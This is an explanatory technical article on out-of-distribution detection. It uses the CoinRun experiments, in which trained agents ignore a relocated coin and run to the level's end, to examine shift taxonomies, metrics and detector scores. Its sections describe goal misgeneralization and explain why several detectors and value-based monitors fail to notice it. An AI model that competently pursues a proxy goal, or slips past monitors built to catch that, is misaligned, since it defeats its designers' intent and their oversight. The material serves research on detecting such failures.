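# Out-of-distribution detection: telling harmless novelty from shifts that matter to an agent's goal

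## What an out-of-distribution detector does, and the coin it should notice

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. These inputs are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and inputs from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution (ID). Good test results for a model, such as a neural network that labels photographs, are evidence only that it works on inputs similar to its training data. A detector runs beside the model and raises an alarm when an input looks OOD, so that a person or a fallback procedure can take over.

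Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed standard tasks and measures for the problem. They worried that classifiers often fail without warning. When they fed random noise to a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, it assigned a 91% probability to the digit it picked. Much of the later work also deals with image classifiers, where the failure is a wrong label. A system that acts can fail differently, by skilfully pursuing something its designers did not want, as a simple video game shows.

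### The relocated coin

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The game belongs to Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games in which a program generates the levels, so players cannot rely on memorised moves. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The designers set the reward at 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. Training produces a policy, here a neural network that takes the current screen image and outputs the next move. The agents trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. In the basic version of the experiment, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and touching it ended the episode.

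For the test, the researchers put the coin at a random spot the agent could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that simply runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out a baseline for how often an agent would hit the coin if it could not see it. Their agents hit the coin more often than this baseline, even when the coin had never moved during training, so seeing it had some influence. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with another learning algorithm and a network that has a memory, averaging over ten training runs. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, and they concluded that the reward it still earned came from accidental collisions.

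The agent might have been running to the right or heading for the wall where the coin used to be. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going. Their training method uses a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the policy's learning. The critic's estimate was highest at the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. So the policy and the critic had learned different stand-ins for the coin. A monitor that read only the critic's estimate would have had almost no way to detect that the coin had moved.

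### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Reaching the right-hand end is a proxy goal, which the agent learned to pursue because in training it coincided with what the designers intended. Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in situations where it no longer coincides with the intended goal. The reward was correct throughout, but on the training levels a policy that seeks the coin and a policy that runs right receive the same reward, so the reward cannot be used to distinguish them. Which policy the agent learns depends on what the network and the learning algorithm pick up most easily. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it depends on simpler features of the input, or when it provides more frequent feedback than the intended goal does.

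The word "goal" describes behaviour in this literature. Shah and colleagues say their definition requires neither an internal representation of a goal nor a desire to pursue one.

An agent that falls into a pit or gets stuck has a different problem, a failure of capability. To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an observed path: the agent was seeking some goal, or it was a "device" following a fixed rule that links observations to moves. They tested this on simulated paths in a small grid world. The method gave a 0.9999 probability of goal-seeking both for paths that led to the goal's old location and for those of a policy that found the true goal wherever it was. The probability was 0.067 for a policy that wandered at random when started from an unfamiliar square. Someone watching for clumsy behaviour would therefore notice the wandering policy but miss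 the agent with the wrong goal.

Shah and colleagues add that the model must also be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, which roughly means that a little further tuning would enable it to achieve that goal. Otherwise, they would class the case as a capability failure.

Agents also behave in this orderly way outside CoinRun. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, and trained most of them on a second target object in a later stage. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, some with a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training, and summarised each agent's choices as one score per object. In about 90% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, although nothing in training had required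 a consistent ranking.

Predicting the ranking is harder. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape tended to matter more than colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more in that case.

### Moving the coin during training

The obvious fix is to vary the coin's position during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the coin far more reliably in the test, and larger shares helped more. Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of positions, and an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

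The 2% figure is easy to over-read because, as Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Langosco and colleagues tried no smaller nonzero share. The 2025 paper also analyses what happens when "distinguishing" levels are rare. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is ideal for the proxy goal does badly on the true one. An example would be a level with the coin halfway along, where running right can miss it. Suppose such levels make up a share α of training, and the total reward on any level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops a little short of the best possible average, say by ε. If α is no larger than ε, the proxy policy also falls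 within ε of the best average, so the training objective does not rule it out.

The argument shows that misgeneralization is possible when the share of distinguishing levels is below some threshold, but it doesn't give the threshold for a particular game. In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a mouse pursued cheese or treasure chests in grid mazes. With ordinary training on randomly sampled levels, it misgeneralized in two of the three tasks until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third task, about 1% was enough to prevent this. CoinRun's 2% is therefore best not applied to other games.

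A larger problem is that someone has to know to vary the coin's position. In a game with one coin, this is easy to see in hindsight. Shah and colleagues consider it a core difficulty to anticipate all the relevant kinds of variety before deployment, and they point out that any training set has many features that never change. They also recommend monitoring models in use to detect goal misgeneralization before it does serious damage. An OOD detector is a natural candidate for that job because it doesn't need a list of what might change.

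### A score and a threshold

A detector consists of a scoring function and a threshold. In the notation of Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark of detectors for image classifiers, the function S assigns each input x a number, and the detector raises an alarm when

S(x) ≥ λ

where λ is the threshold. Below λ it stays silent. The baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel takes its score from the probability that the classifier gives to its favourite label: the lower that probability, the stronger the case for an alarm. Many other scores exist, and the choice among them decides what kind of strangeness the detector can register. The threshold decides how much strangeness it takes. A low λ catches more OOD inputs and disturbs people more often over ordinary ones.

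Each threshold gives a different tradeoff between correct alarms and false alarms, so researchers like to evaluate the score independently of any threshold. They usually use the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false alarms as the threshold varies. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen ID input.

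If three ID inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and three OOD inputs score 3, 5 and 6, there are nine pairs of one OOD and one ID input. The OOD inputs at 5 and 6 score higher than all three ID inputs, which puts six pairs in the right order. The OOD input at 3 scores higher than the ID inputs at 1 and 2 but lower than the one at 4, which adds two more. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. An uninformative score gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

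Even with an AUROC of 0.89, the operator still has to choose the threshold λ. With λ at 3, this detector catches every OOD input but also flags the ID input that scores 4. With λ at 5, it raises no false alarms but misses the OOD input that scores 3.

The AUROC also doesn't depend on how common OOD inputs are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that it is not ideal when one class is much rarer than the other. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a detector that catches 95% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of ID inputs will raise about fifty false alarms for every correct one.

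The other common measure, FPR95, is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, but papers disagree about which class is "positive". Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so they set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs, and their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector falsely flags. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, treat ID as positive. Their score also runs in the opposite direction, with high values for familiar inputs, and they set the threshold so that about 95% of ID inputs pass as ID. Their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector lets through.

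The two numbers can differ on the same data, as they do if the OOD score of 5 in the small example is changed to 3.5. With only three inputs in each class, a true positive rate of at least 95% requires getting all three positives right. If the paper treats OOD as positive, the threshold must come down to 3 to catch every OOD input. One of the three ID inputs is then flagged by mistake, so the FPR95 is 33%. If the paper treats ID as positive, the threshold must be above 4 to let every ID input pass. Two of the three OOD inputs then pass as well, so the FPR95 is 67%. The AUROC stays the same when the classes are swapped and the scores reversed.

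Papers have long been inconsistent about whether ID or OOD inputs count as positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts ID as positive, as does the first version of the benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022), though version 1.5 reversed this. According to *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), papers cite one another and switch between the two conventions without saying so. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) found that some papers do not state their choice. For someone running a real system, the choice determines whether a false positive is a missed danger or a needless interruption.

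Both measures also require test inputs that are already labelled ID or OOD. In image benchmarks, an OOD input is usually a picture of something outside the training classes, such as a car shown to an animal classifier. The relocated coin doesn't fit this definition well, because the coin, the wall and the platforms all appeared in training. A single frame may differ only in that a small yellow disc is some way to the left of its old place. The coin is no longer at the right-hand end of the level, so the change is in how familiar objects are related. Repainting the sky behind an ordinary training level, by contrast, changes much of the image, but running right still leads to the coin.

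Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a distinguishing level only by which policies succeed on it, regardless of how the level looks. An OOD score typically measures some kind of unfamiliarity and takes no account of what the designers wanted. This leaves open whether an alarm for unfamiliarity can also warn that pursuing the proxy goal no longer achieves the intended one. Unfamiliar levels may be distinguishing levels often enough for the alarm to be useful, and researchers have tried detectors on the relocated coin itself.

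## Semantic, covariate and correlation shift

The term "out-of-distribution" covers both repainting CoinRun's sky, which is harmless, and moving its coin, which is harmful. Researchers have more specific terms for what changed, and most of them come from supervised learning, where each training example pairs an input x, such as a photograph, with its correct label y. The distribution of inputs is written p(x), the distribution of labels is p(y), and the probability that y is the correct label for a given x is p(y|x).

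### New appearances and new classes

Covariate shift is a change in p(x), the distribution of the input variables (or "covariates"), that leaves p(y|x) unchanged. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to classify cartoons of them. The pictures look different, but the relationship between pictures and labels is the same because a cartoon of a cat is still labelled "cat". Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then has to work at night.

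Inputs can also shift without any of them looking new. An early statistical paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, deals with cases such as sample surveys, where some kinds of people may be more common among the respondents than in the population. It proposes weighting each observation to correct for this. When the statistical model has the wrong form, the best weight in large samples is the covariate's frequency in the population divided by its frequency in the sample. Such a model can fit well for some inputs and badly for others, so a covariate shift can make it less accurate even though the correct label for each input stays the same.

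In image classification, semantic shift occurs when classes that were absent from training appear at test time. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) formally defines it as the case where the training and test labels do not overlap, so every test label had probability zero in training. For example, any label that a classifier trained only on "cat" and "dog" gives to a picture of a car is wrong.

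The two shifts usually call for different responses. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) explains that researchers mostly use covariate shift to test whether a model can still give the right answer. Under semantic shift, the right answer is not one of the model's classes, so the model should decline to answer. A detector should therefore flag the car but ignore a cartoon cat that the classifier labels correctly.

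A single image can show both semantic and covariate shift, so Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) treat them as two separate axes in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. They point out that a common test, in which a classifier trained on ImageNet is shown photographs from the Places collection, changes both the classes and the style of the images. A detector that does well on this test may be detecting either change.

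### A cat and a dog-or-vehicle classifier

Whether a shift is semantic or covariate depends on what the labels mean. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky show this with a classifier that is trained on only two classes, dogs and vehicles, and then shown a cat. "Cat" was not a training class, so the shift can be read as semantic. But every dog in the training set was also an animal, and the classifier may have learned to separate animals from vehicles. On that reading, the cat is a new kind of animal that belongs in the same class as the dogs, and the shift is covariate.

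Which reading is right depends on the system's purpose. Grouping the cat with the dogs is correct if the classifier is meant to stop a car from hitting animals, but an error if it is meant to count the dogs in a kennel. The training data can't be used to choose between the readings, because "dog" and "animal" give the same label to every training picture, much as seeking the coin and running right produce the same behaviour on every ordinary CoinRun level.

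Yang and colleagues avoided such cases in their own collection of test images. They widened each training class to a broader category that still excluded the other training classes, and they left out new classes that fell inside one of these categories. For example, if the training classes are dogs and vehicles, "dog" widens to "animal", so cats are left out of the test. This makes the benchmark cleaner, but it doesn't show which boundary a particular network has learned.

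### Competing definitions of "semantic"

Papers define "semantic shift" differently. The 2021 survey by Yang and colleagues defines it as a change in p(y), the distribution of labels. This includes new classes, but also old classes in new proportions, such as a test set with nine dogs to every cat instead of one. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) reserves "semantic shift" for new classes and calls a change in the distribution of known labels "label shift".

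Wang and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in p(y|x) while p(x) stays the same. In their own experiments, however, the new classes come with new pictures, so p(x) changes too. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) also links the term to a changed relationship between inputs and labels. Hodge and colleagues use "semantic" as an umbrella term for label shift and concept shift, in which the inputs stay the same but their correct labels change. In CoinRun, a concept shift would occur if the designers decided that the player should now avoid coins. The screens would look the same, so no score computed from them could detect the change.

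*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) defines semantic and covariate shift by the scale of the image content that changes. Semantic shift is a change in an image's low-frequency content (its broad patches of light and colour) while the fine detail keeps its usual relation to those patches. Covariate shift is a change in the fine detail while the broad patches stay the same. Repainting CoinRun's sky in a different plain colour mostly changes broad patches, so it is a semantic shift if this definition is read literally, but a covariate shift under the definition based on new classes. A reported success at detecting "semantic shift" is therefore hard to interpret without the paper's own definition.

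### "Sensory" and "semantic" in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no labelled examples, so these definitions don't carry over directly. An agent's world consists of states, actions, rewards and transition dynamics, which are the probabilities of each next state given the current state and the agent's action. The agent may see only an observation of the state, such as a screen image. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) adapted the survey's vocabulary to this setting in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*. A sensory anomaly, such as a smudge on a camera lens, changes the observations but not the dynamics. A semantic anomaly changes the dynamics, for example by altering gravity.

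In their benchmark, the same kind of noise can be either one, depending on where it enters. In one group of environments, the simulator computes the next state correctly and then adds noise to what the agent sees. In another, the noise alters the state before the simulator computes the next one, so it changes what happens next in the environment.

Neither name indicates how much damage to expect. Nasvytis and colleagues chose three noise strengths that reduce an agent's reward by about 1%, 25% and 50% when it trains under the noise. They used comparable strengths for sensory and semantic anomalies.

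This usage has spread. *DEEDEE* (2025), which proposes a faster detector, classes changed wind or gravity as semantic. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) also cites the two categories, and Hodge and colleagues add the example of changed tyre friction. Nasvytis and colleagues regard their semantic anomalies as very similar to semantic shift in image classification, but the parallel is loose. Changed gravity can alter which move is best on a familiar screen without introducing any new kind of object. If the best move is treated as the label, that looks more like concept shift than like a new class.

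The repainted sky is a sensory anomaly. The relocated coin is neither sensory nor semantic, because the game still draws each state in the same way and the player still runs and jumps as before. A finer scheme has a place for it. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divide one step of interaction into five components that can change:

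- the distribution of initial states
- the way states produce observations
- the way the agent's chosen policy is carried out
- the transition dynamics
- the reward mechanism

The relocated coin belongs under initial states, since the level starts with the coin somewhere else. An unfamiliar arrangement of platforms would belong there too, even if the agent crosses them without trouble and the coin is in its usual place. The category shows which component changed, but it doesn't separate a harmless change from one that defeats the agent's training. Wibowo and colleagues also leave open how to work out from an agent's experience which component has changed.

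### Diversity shift and correlation shift

The coin matters because of its relation to the end of the level. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) offer a way to measure changes in such relations. An input has features, such as shape and colour, and they assume that a fixed rule assigns labels based on only some of them, in both training and test. An aeroplane is an aeroplane whatever its colour, and whether it is flying or parked, so its shape would be a causal feature in their sense and its colour a non-causal one. They also assume that each label is as common in test as in training, which researchers can arrange by reweighting the data.

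Let p stand for probabilities in the training data, q for probabilities in the test data, and z for a value of a non-causal feature. Some values occur in only one of the two datasets, as blue does if blue aeroplanes appear only in the test. These are the unshared values, for which p(z)·q(z) = 0. Values that occur in both datasets are shared. Diversity shift is computed over the unshared values:

D_div = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over unshared z

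For an unshared value, either p(z) or q(z) is zero, so the difference between them is the density in the dataset where the value occurs. The integral is the share of training data whose values never occur in the test data, plus the share of test data whose values never occur in training. Each share is at most 1, so the factor of ½ keeps the total between 0 and 1. The measure is symmetric, so a colour that disappears after training counts as much as a colour that is new in the test data, although an OOD detector can only flag the new one.

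Correlation shift is computed over the shared values:

D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over shared z, with the sum over all labels y

The sum measures how far the feature's relation to the label has changed. Suppose red always went with label A in training and always goes with label B in the test. For red, the probability of A falls from 1 to 0 and that of B rises from 0 to 1, so the sum is 2, its maximum. If red goes with the two labels in the same proportions as before, the sum is 0. The square root is a weight that is small when the value is rare in either dataset, so an odd pairing seen once or twice has little effect. The factor of ½ again keeps the result between 0 and 1.

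Correlation shift is easy to confuse with concept shift, since a conditional probability of the label changes in both. Concept shift changes the correct label for the whole input, whereas correlation shift leaves that label the same and changes only how one feature correlates with it.

The formulas require the true distributions, so Ye and colleagues estimate them. They train a network to predict whether an image and its label come from the training set or the test set, so that it learns features that differ between the two. They then estimate the density of each set in the network's feature space, treat densities close to zero as zero, and approximate the integrals by sampling.

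These estimates clearly separate familiar datasets. PACS contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. When the test uses a style absent from training, its diversity shift is 0.81 and its correlation shift is 0.00. Colored MNIST contains handwritten digits in red or green, and the link between colour and digit changes between training and test. Its diversity shift is 0.00 and its correlation shift is 0.55. ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for ImageNet, looks virtually the same as the original, but networks do worse on it. Its diversity shift is 0.01 and its correlation shift is 0.49.

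The exact figures are less reliable than the pattern. Diversity shift cannot exceed 1, but the estimate for a set of tissue images from different hospitals was 1.07, with an error of 0.80, and a run on PACS with a different network produced 2.68. The method also needs a whole set of labelled test data, so it can be used to describe a shift after the fact but not to flag a single input as it arrives.

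Ye and colleagues also tested whether general-purpose distances between datasets detect correlation shift. In a version of Colored MNIST, they gradually changed the link between colour and digit in the test set while keeping the same two colours. Their estimate of correlation shift rose from 0.00 to 0.67, but maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance that compares averages over the two datasets, rose only from 0.00 to 0.01. When they turned the test digits blue instead, it rose to 1.00. This distance compares whole datasets, while an OOD detector scores single inputs, so the result may not apply to detectors. It does show that a measure can respond strongly to a new colour but hardly at all to a change in which digits familiar colours appear with.

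The distinction between diversity shift and correlation shift matters for training models to handle shifts as well as for detecting them. Ye and colleagues compared ordinary training with methods designed to handle shifts, giving a method one point for each dataset where it did better than ordinary training and subtracting one for each where it did worse. On the four datasets dominated by diversity shift, RSC scored +2 and VREx scored −1. On the three dominated by correlation shift, RSC scored −1 and VREx scored +1. None of the methods they tested consistently beat ordinary training on both groups.

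### A mirrored CoinRun

A simplified, invented version of CoinRun is small enough to work through by hand. The player starts in the middle of the level. A wall marks the level's end, which is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the coin is at the far left or the far right. In training, the coin is always on the same side as the end. In the test, the coin's side is independent of the end's side. The correct label is the direction of the coin, but the agent has learned to run to the end.

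| End | Coin | Share of training levels | Share of test levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 50% | 25% |
| Right | Right | 50% | 25% |
| Left | Right | 0% | 25% |
| Right | Left | 0% | 25% |

Take "side of the end" as the feature. Left and right each have probability ½ in training and in the test, so both values are shared and the diversity shift is 0. In training, an end on the right meant that "right" was the correct label with probability 1. In the test, that probability is ½. The probability of "left" rises from 0 to ½, so the two differences sum to 1. The same holds for an end on the left. Each value has the weight √(½·½) = ½, which gives

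D_cor = ½ × (½ × 1 + ½ × 1) = 0.5

Now take "coin and end on the same side" as the feature, with the values yes and no. "No" never occurs in training and has probability ½ in the test, so it is an unshared value:

D_div = ½ × |0 − ½| = 0.25

"Yes" is a shared value. Given "yes", the coin is equally likely to be on the left or the right in both training and test, so the correlation shift is 0.

The event is a pure correlation shift under the first feature and a pure diversity shift under the second. If x is the whole screen, it is also a covariate shift, because the correct direction for each screen stays the same and only how often each screen appears changes.

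Ye and colleagues define their measures for non-causal features. The second feature does not strictly qualify, because it depends partly on the coin's side, which determines the label. Their estimator has the same problem, because the network's internal values can mix causal and non-causal features. They argue that this does little harm, since a causal feature occurs in both datasets and keeps its relation to the label.

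The choice of feature also determines which shifts a detector can detect. Suppose a detector scores how rare the end's side was in training, does the same for the coin's side, and adds the two scores. Each side occurred half the time, so every level gets the same total. The AUROC counts a tie between an OOD input and an ID input as half right, so this detector gets 0.5, no better than chance.

Jaziri and colleagues prove more generally that if many different inputs can share the same score, some altered input distributions produce exactly the same distribution of scores as the training data. A test that uses only the score then flags the altered data exactly as often as it flags training data. The theorem doesn't show how often such shifts arise in practice, but in the mirrored game, one arises if the coin simply stops following the end of the level.

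A second detector raises an alarm exactly when the coin and the end are on opposite sides. It never flags a training level, and it catches every level where running to the end takes the agent away from the coin. If every test level counts as OOD, however, half of the OOD levels have the coin in the usual place and receive the same score as the training levels. In a random pair of one OOD level and one ID level, the OOD level gets the higher score half the time, and the other half are ties:

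AUROC = ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75

No detector could do better under this criterion, because the matched test levels look just like training levels. The FPR95, with OOD as the positive class, is even more misleading. It is 100%, because the detector cannot flag 95% of the test levels without also flagging every training level. If only the mismatched levels count as OOD, the same scores give an AUROC of 1 and an FPR95 of 0%.

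Which levels matter depends on the agent as well as the game. An agent that had learned to seek the coin would do well on all four kinds of level, so every alarm from the second detector would be about harmless novelty.

### Visible changes and changes that matter

None of the named shifts is harmless or goal-relevant by definition, and how visible a change is doesn't determine whether it matters either. Jaziri and colleagues note that a few black pixels hardly affect a network's output, while adversarial images look almost the same as ordinary ones but produce drastically different outputs. They also scored several kinds of OOD input with standard detectors. Adversarial images and flipped photographs both scored fairly close to ordinary images, while pictures of butterflies and handwritten digits scored as more novel.

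A large change can matter as well. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car developed for the European market that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. With visibility and relevance as separate questions, there are four kinds of case:

| | Harmless | Goal-relevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Clearly visible** | CoinRun's sky has a new colour, but the coin is still at the right-hand end. | A car trained on European traffic signs meets a Chinese one and misreads it. |
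| **Barely visible** | A photograph has a few black pixels, and the classifier still gives the right label. | The coin is a short way from its old place, and the agent runs past it. |

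## How detectors compute a score, and what each score misses

What a detector can register depends on where it takes its measurements. An image classifier offers three places: the image itself, the network's internal numbers and the output. In a typical network, the layers up to the second-last turn the image x into a feature vector z, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. The last layer combines these into one number per class, the logit f_k(x) for class k. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

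p(k|x) = exp f_k(x) / Σ_j exp f_j(x)

Many scores are post-hoc, meaning that they work on a network that someone has already trained, without any retraining.

### Output scores

The simplest detectors use only the output. Three common scores, all written so that a higher value means a stronger case for an alarm, are

S_MSP(x) = −max_k p(k|x)

S_logit(x) = −max_k f_k(x)

S_energy(x) = −log Σ_k exp f_k(x)

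Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline uses the maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed the maximum logit in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, and Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed the energy in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities alone but changes the other two scores. An invented classifier with three classes shows the effect:

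| Input | Logits (cat, dog, car) | Highest probability | Highest logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a cat | 10, 2, 0 | 0.9996 | 10 | 10.00 |
| Blurred pet, either cat or dog | 10, 10, 0 | 0.50 | 10 | 10.69 |
| Unfamiliar object | 6, −2, −4 | 0.9996 | 6 | 6.00 |

A detector that uses the highest probability treats the unfamiliar object and the clear cat as equally safe, and ranks the blurred pet as the most suspicious of the three. The unfamiliar object ranks as the most suspicious if the detector uses either the highest logit or the energy.

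Both problems occur in real networks. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has many classes that look alike. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a classifier may spread its probability over several of them, so a low maximum probability can mean only that the exact class is hard to tell. Switching to the maximum logit raised the average AUROC over five OOD datasets from 0.846 to 0.872 for a network trained on ImageNet, and from 0.760 to 0.858 for one trained on Places365, a collection of scenes.

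Liu and colleagues illustrate the other problem with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its highest probability was 1.0 for one ID image and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. An identity explains the difference:

log max_k p(k|x) = max_k f_k(x) − log Σ_k exp f_k(x)

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for ID images, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the signal. Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of ID images passed. Across six OOD datasets, 51% of OOD images also passed with the softmax score, and 33% passed with the energy score. The energy score raised the average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919, and lowered it on two of the six datasets.

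They also argue that the energy follows the density of the training data. The training loss gives only weak grounds for this, because it depends on the softmax probabilities, which stay the same if all the logits for an image rise by the same amount. The loss therefore doesn't directly fix the overall level of the logits, which the energy measures.

All three scores measure how strongly the network favours the classes it was trained on, not whether the input belongs to any of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) describes cases where the two differ. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, and it classified many dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it classified real trucks. Conversely, classifiers make uncertain predictions for ID photographs that contain objects from several classes. The output scores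 separated such photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

In a test of 14 networks on three OOD datasets, each output score let through more than 60% of OOD images on average, at the threshold where 95% of ID images passed. A useless score would let through 95%. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did no better than a useless score on new sentences from image captions, letting through about 95% of them.

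An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks to give another uncertainty score. Li and colleagues object that uncertainty about which model is right shrinks as ID data accumulate, even though OOD inputs don't become rarer.

### Internal-feature scores

A cat-or-dog classifier might confidently label an aeroplane "dog" even though the aeroplane's feature vector is unlike that of any dog in training. Several scores therefore measure distances between feature vectors. For the Mahalanobis score, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), one computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c. One also computes a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the training features vary around their class means, and how they vary together. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

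S_Maha(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The original version combines such distances from several layers, while Li and colleagues use only z.

The inverse covariance matrix divides each squared deviation by the usual variance in that direction. A deviation of 3 adds 1 to the score along a direction where the training features have a variance of 9, but 36 along a direction where the variance is 0.25. The score can therefore miss a change along a direction in which the training data vary a lot. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) suggests that changes of colour often lie along such directions, which would explain why feature-based detectors miss some image artefacts.

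Giving those directions little weight can also help. In a test on microscope images, *MaRS* (2026) found that the ratio of OOD to ID deviation was 1.64 times larger in the low-variance directions than in the high-variance ones. But the pattern isn't universal. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) found that some networks needed only a few directions for good detection and others needed most of them.

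The Mahalanobis score treats each class as a single cloud of a fixed shape. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops that assumption. It scales every feature vector to length 1, written ẑ = z/‖z‖, and measures the distance to the k-th nearest training vector:

S_kNN(x) = ‖ẑ − ẑ_(k)‖

Scaling discards the length of z, so the score misses an input whose features are unusually weak but point in a familiar direction. The score may also need a large store of training vectors. In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) tested it on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The AUROC was 0.778 with all the training data but 0.448, worse than chance, with 1% of it. They attribute the drop to hubness, a tendency in high-dimensional spaces for a few points to be close neighbours of many others.

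Both scores reuse features that a network learned for sorting images into classes. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, instead trained a network φ for detection itself. Their method, Deep SVDD, learns to map normal data into as small a sphere as possible around a centre c. The score is the squared distance from the centre:

S_SVDD(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

Inputs that land outside the sphere count as anomalies. Keeping the sphere small is meant to make the network extract what normal examples have in common. But a network that mapped every input to c would achieve the smallest possible sphere, and every input would score 0. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class* (2020) addresses this failure. A partial version could matter in CoinRun, where a network trained on the ordinary levels could shrink its sphere by discarding information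 about the coin, and nothing in its training would discourage that.

### Likelihood and reconstruction error

A detector can also do without the classifier and model the images directly. A generative model learns an estimate p(x) of the distribution of training images, and the score is the negative log-likelihood:

S_lik(x) = −log p(x)

Reconstruction methods compress an image, or add noise to it, and then rebuild it. If r(x) is the rebuilt image, a simple score is the squared error:

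S_rec(x) = ‖x − r(x)‖²

Jaziri and colleagues explain that this approach assumes ID images lie on or near a low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible images. A model that has learned the surface should rebuild ID images well and other images badly.

Changing a few pixels has little effect on a reconstruction error summed over the whole image. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two datasets of street scenes in which the anomalous regions fill 0.11% and 0.83% of the image on average. If a model's error per pixel is ten times as high in these regions as elsewhere, the total error rises by about 1% in the first dataset and 7% in the second. Ordinary differences between street scenes can easily hide a rise this small, and Hendrycks and colleagues consider such varied scenes less suitable for reconstruction. The method works well on brain scans and product faults, where normal images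 are more alike and researchers look at the error of each pixel separately.

The relocated coin is also small, and a model that can rebuild a coin in one place may well rebuild it in another. A likelihood-based score could in principle rise much more. A perfect model of CoinRun's training levels would give probability 0 to a level with the coin halfway along, making the score infinite. A trained model comes close only if it has learned the rule linking the coin to the wall, not just what coins and walls look like.

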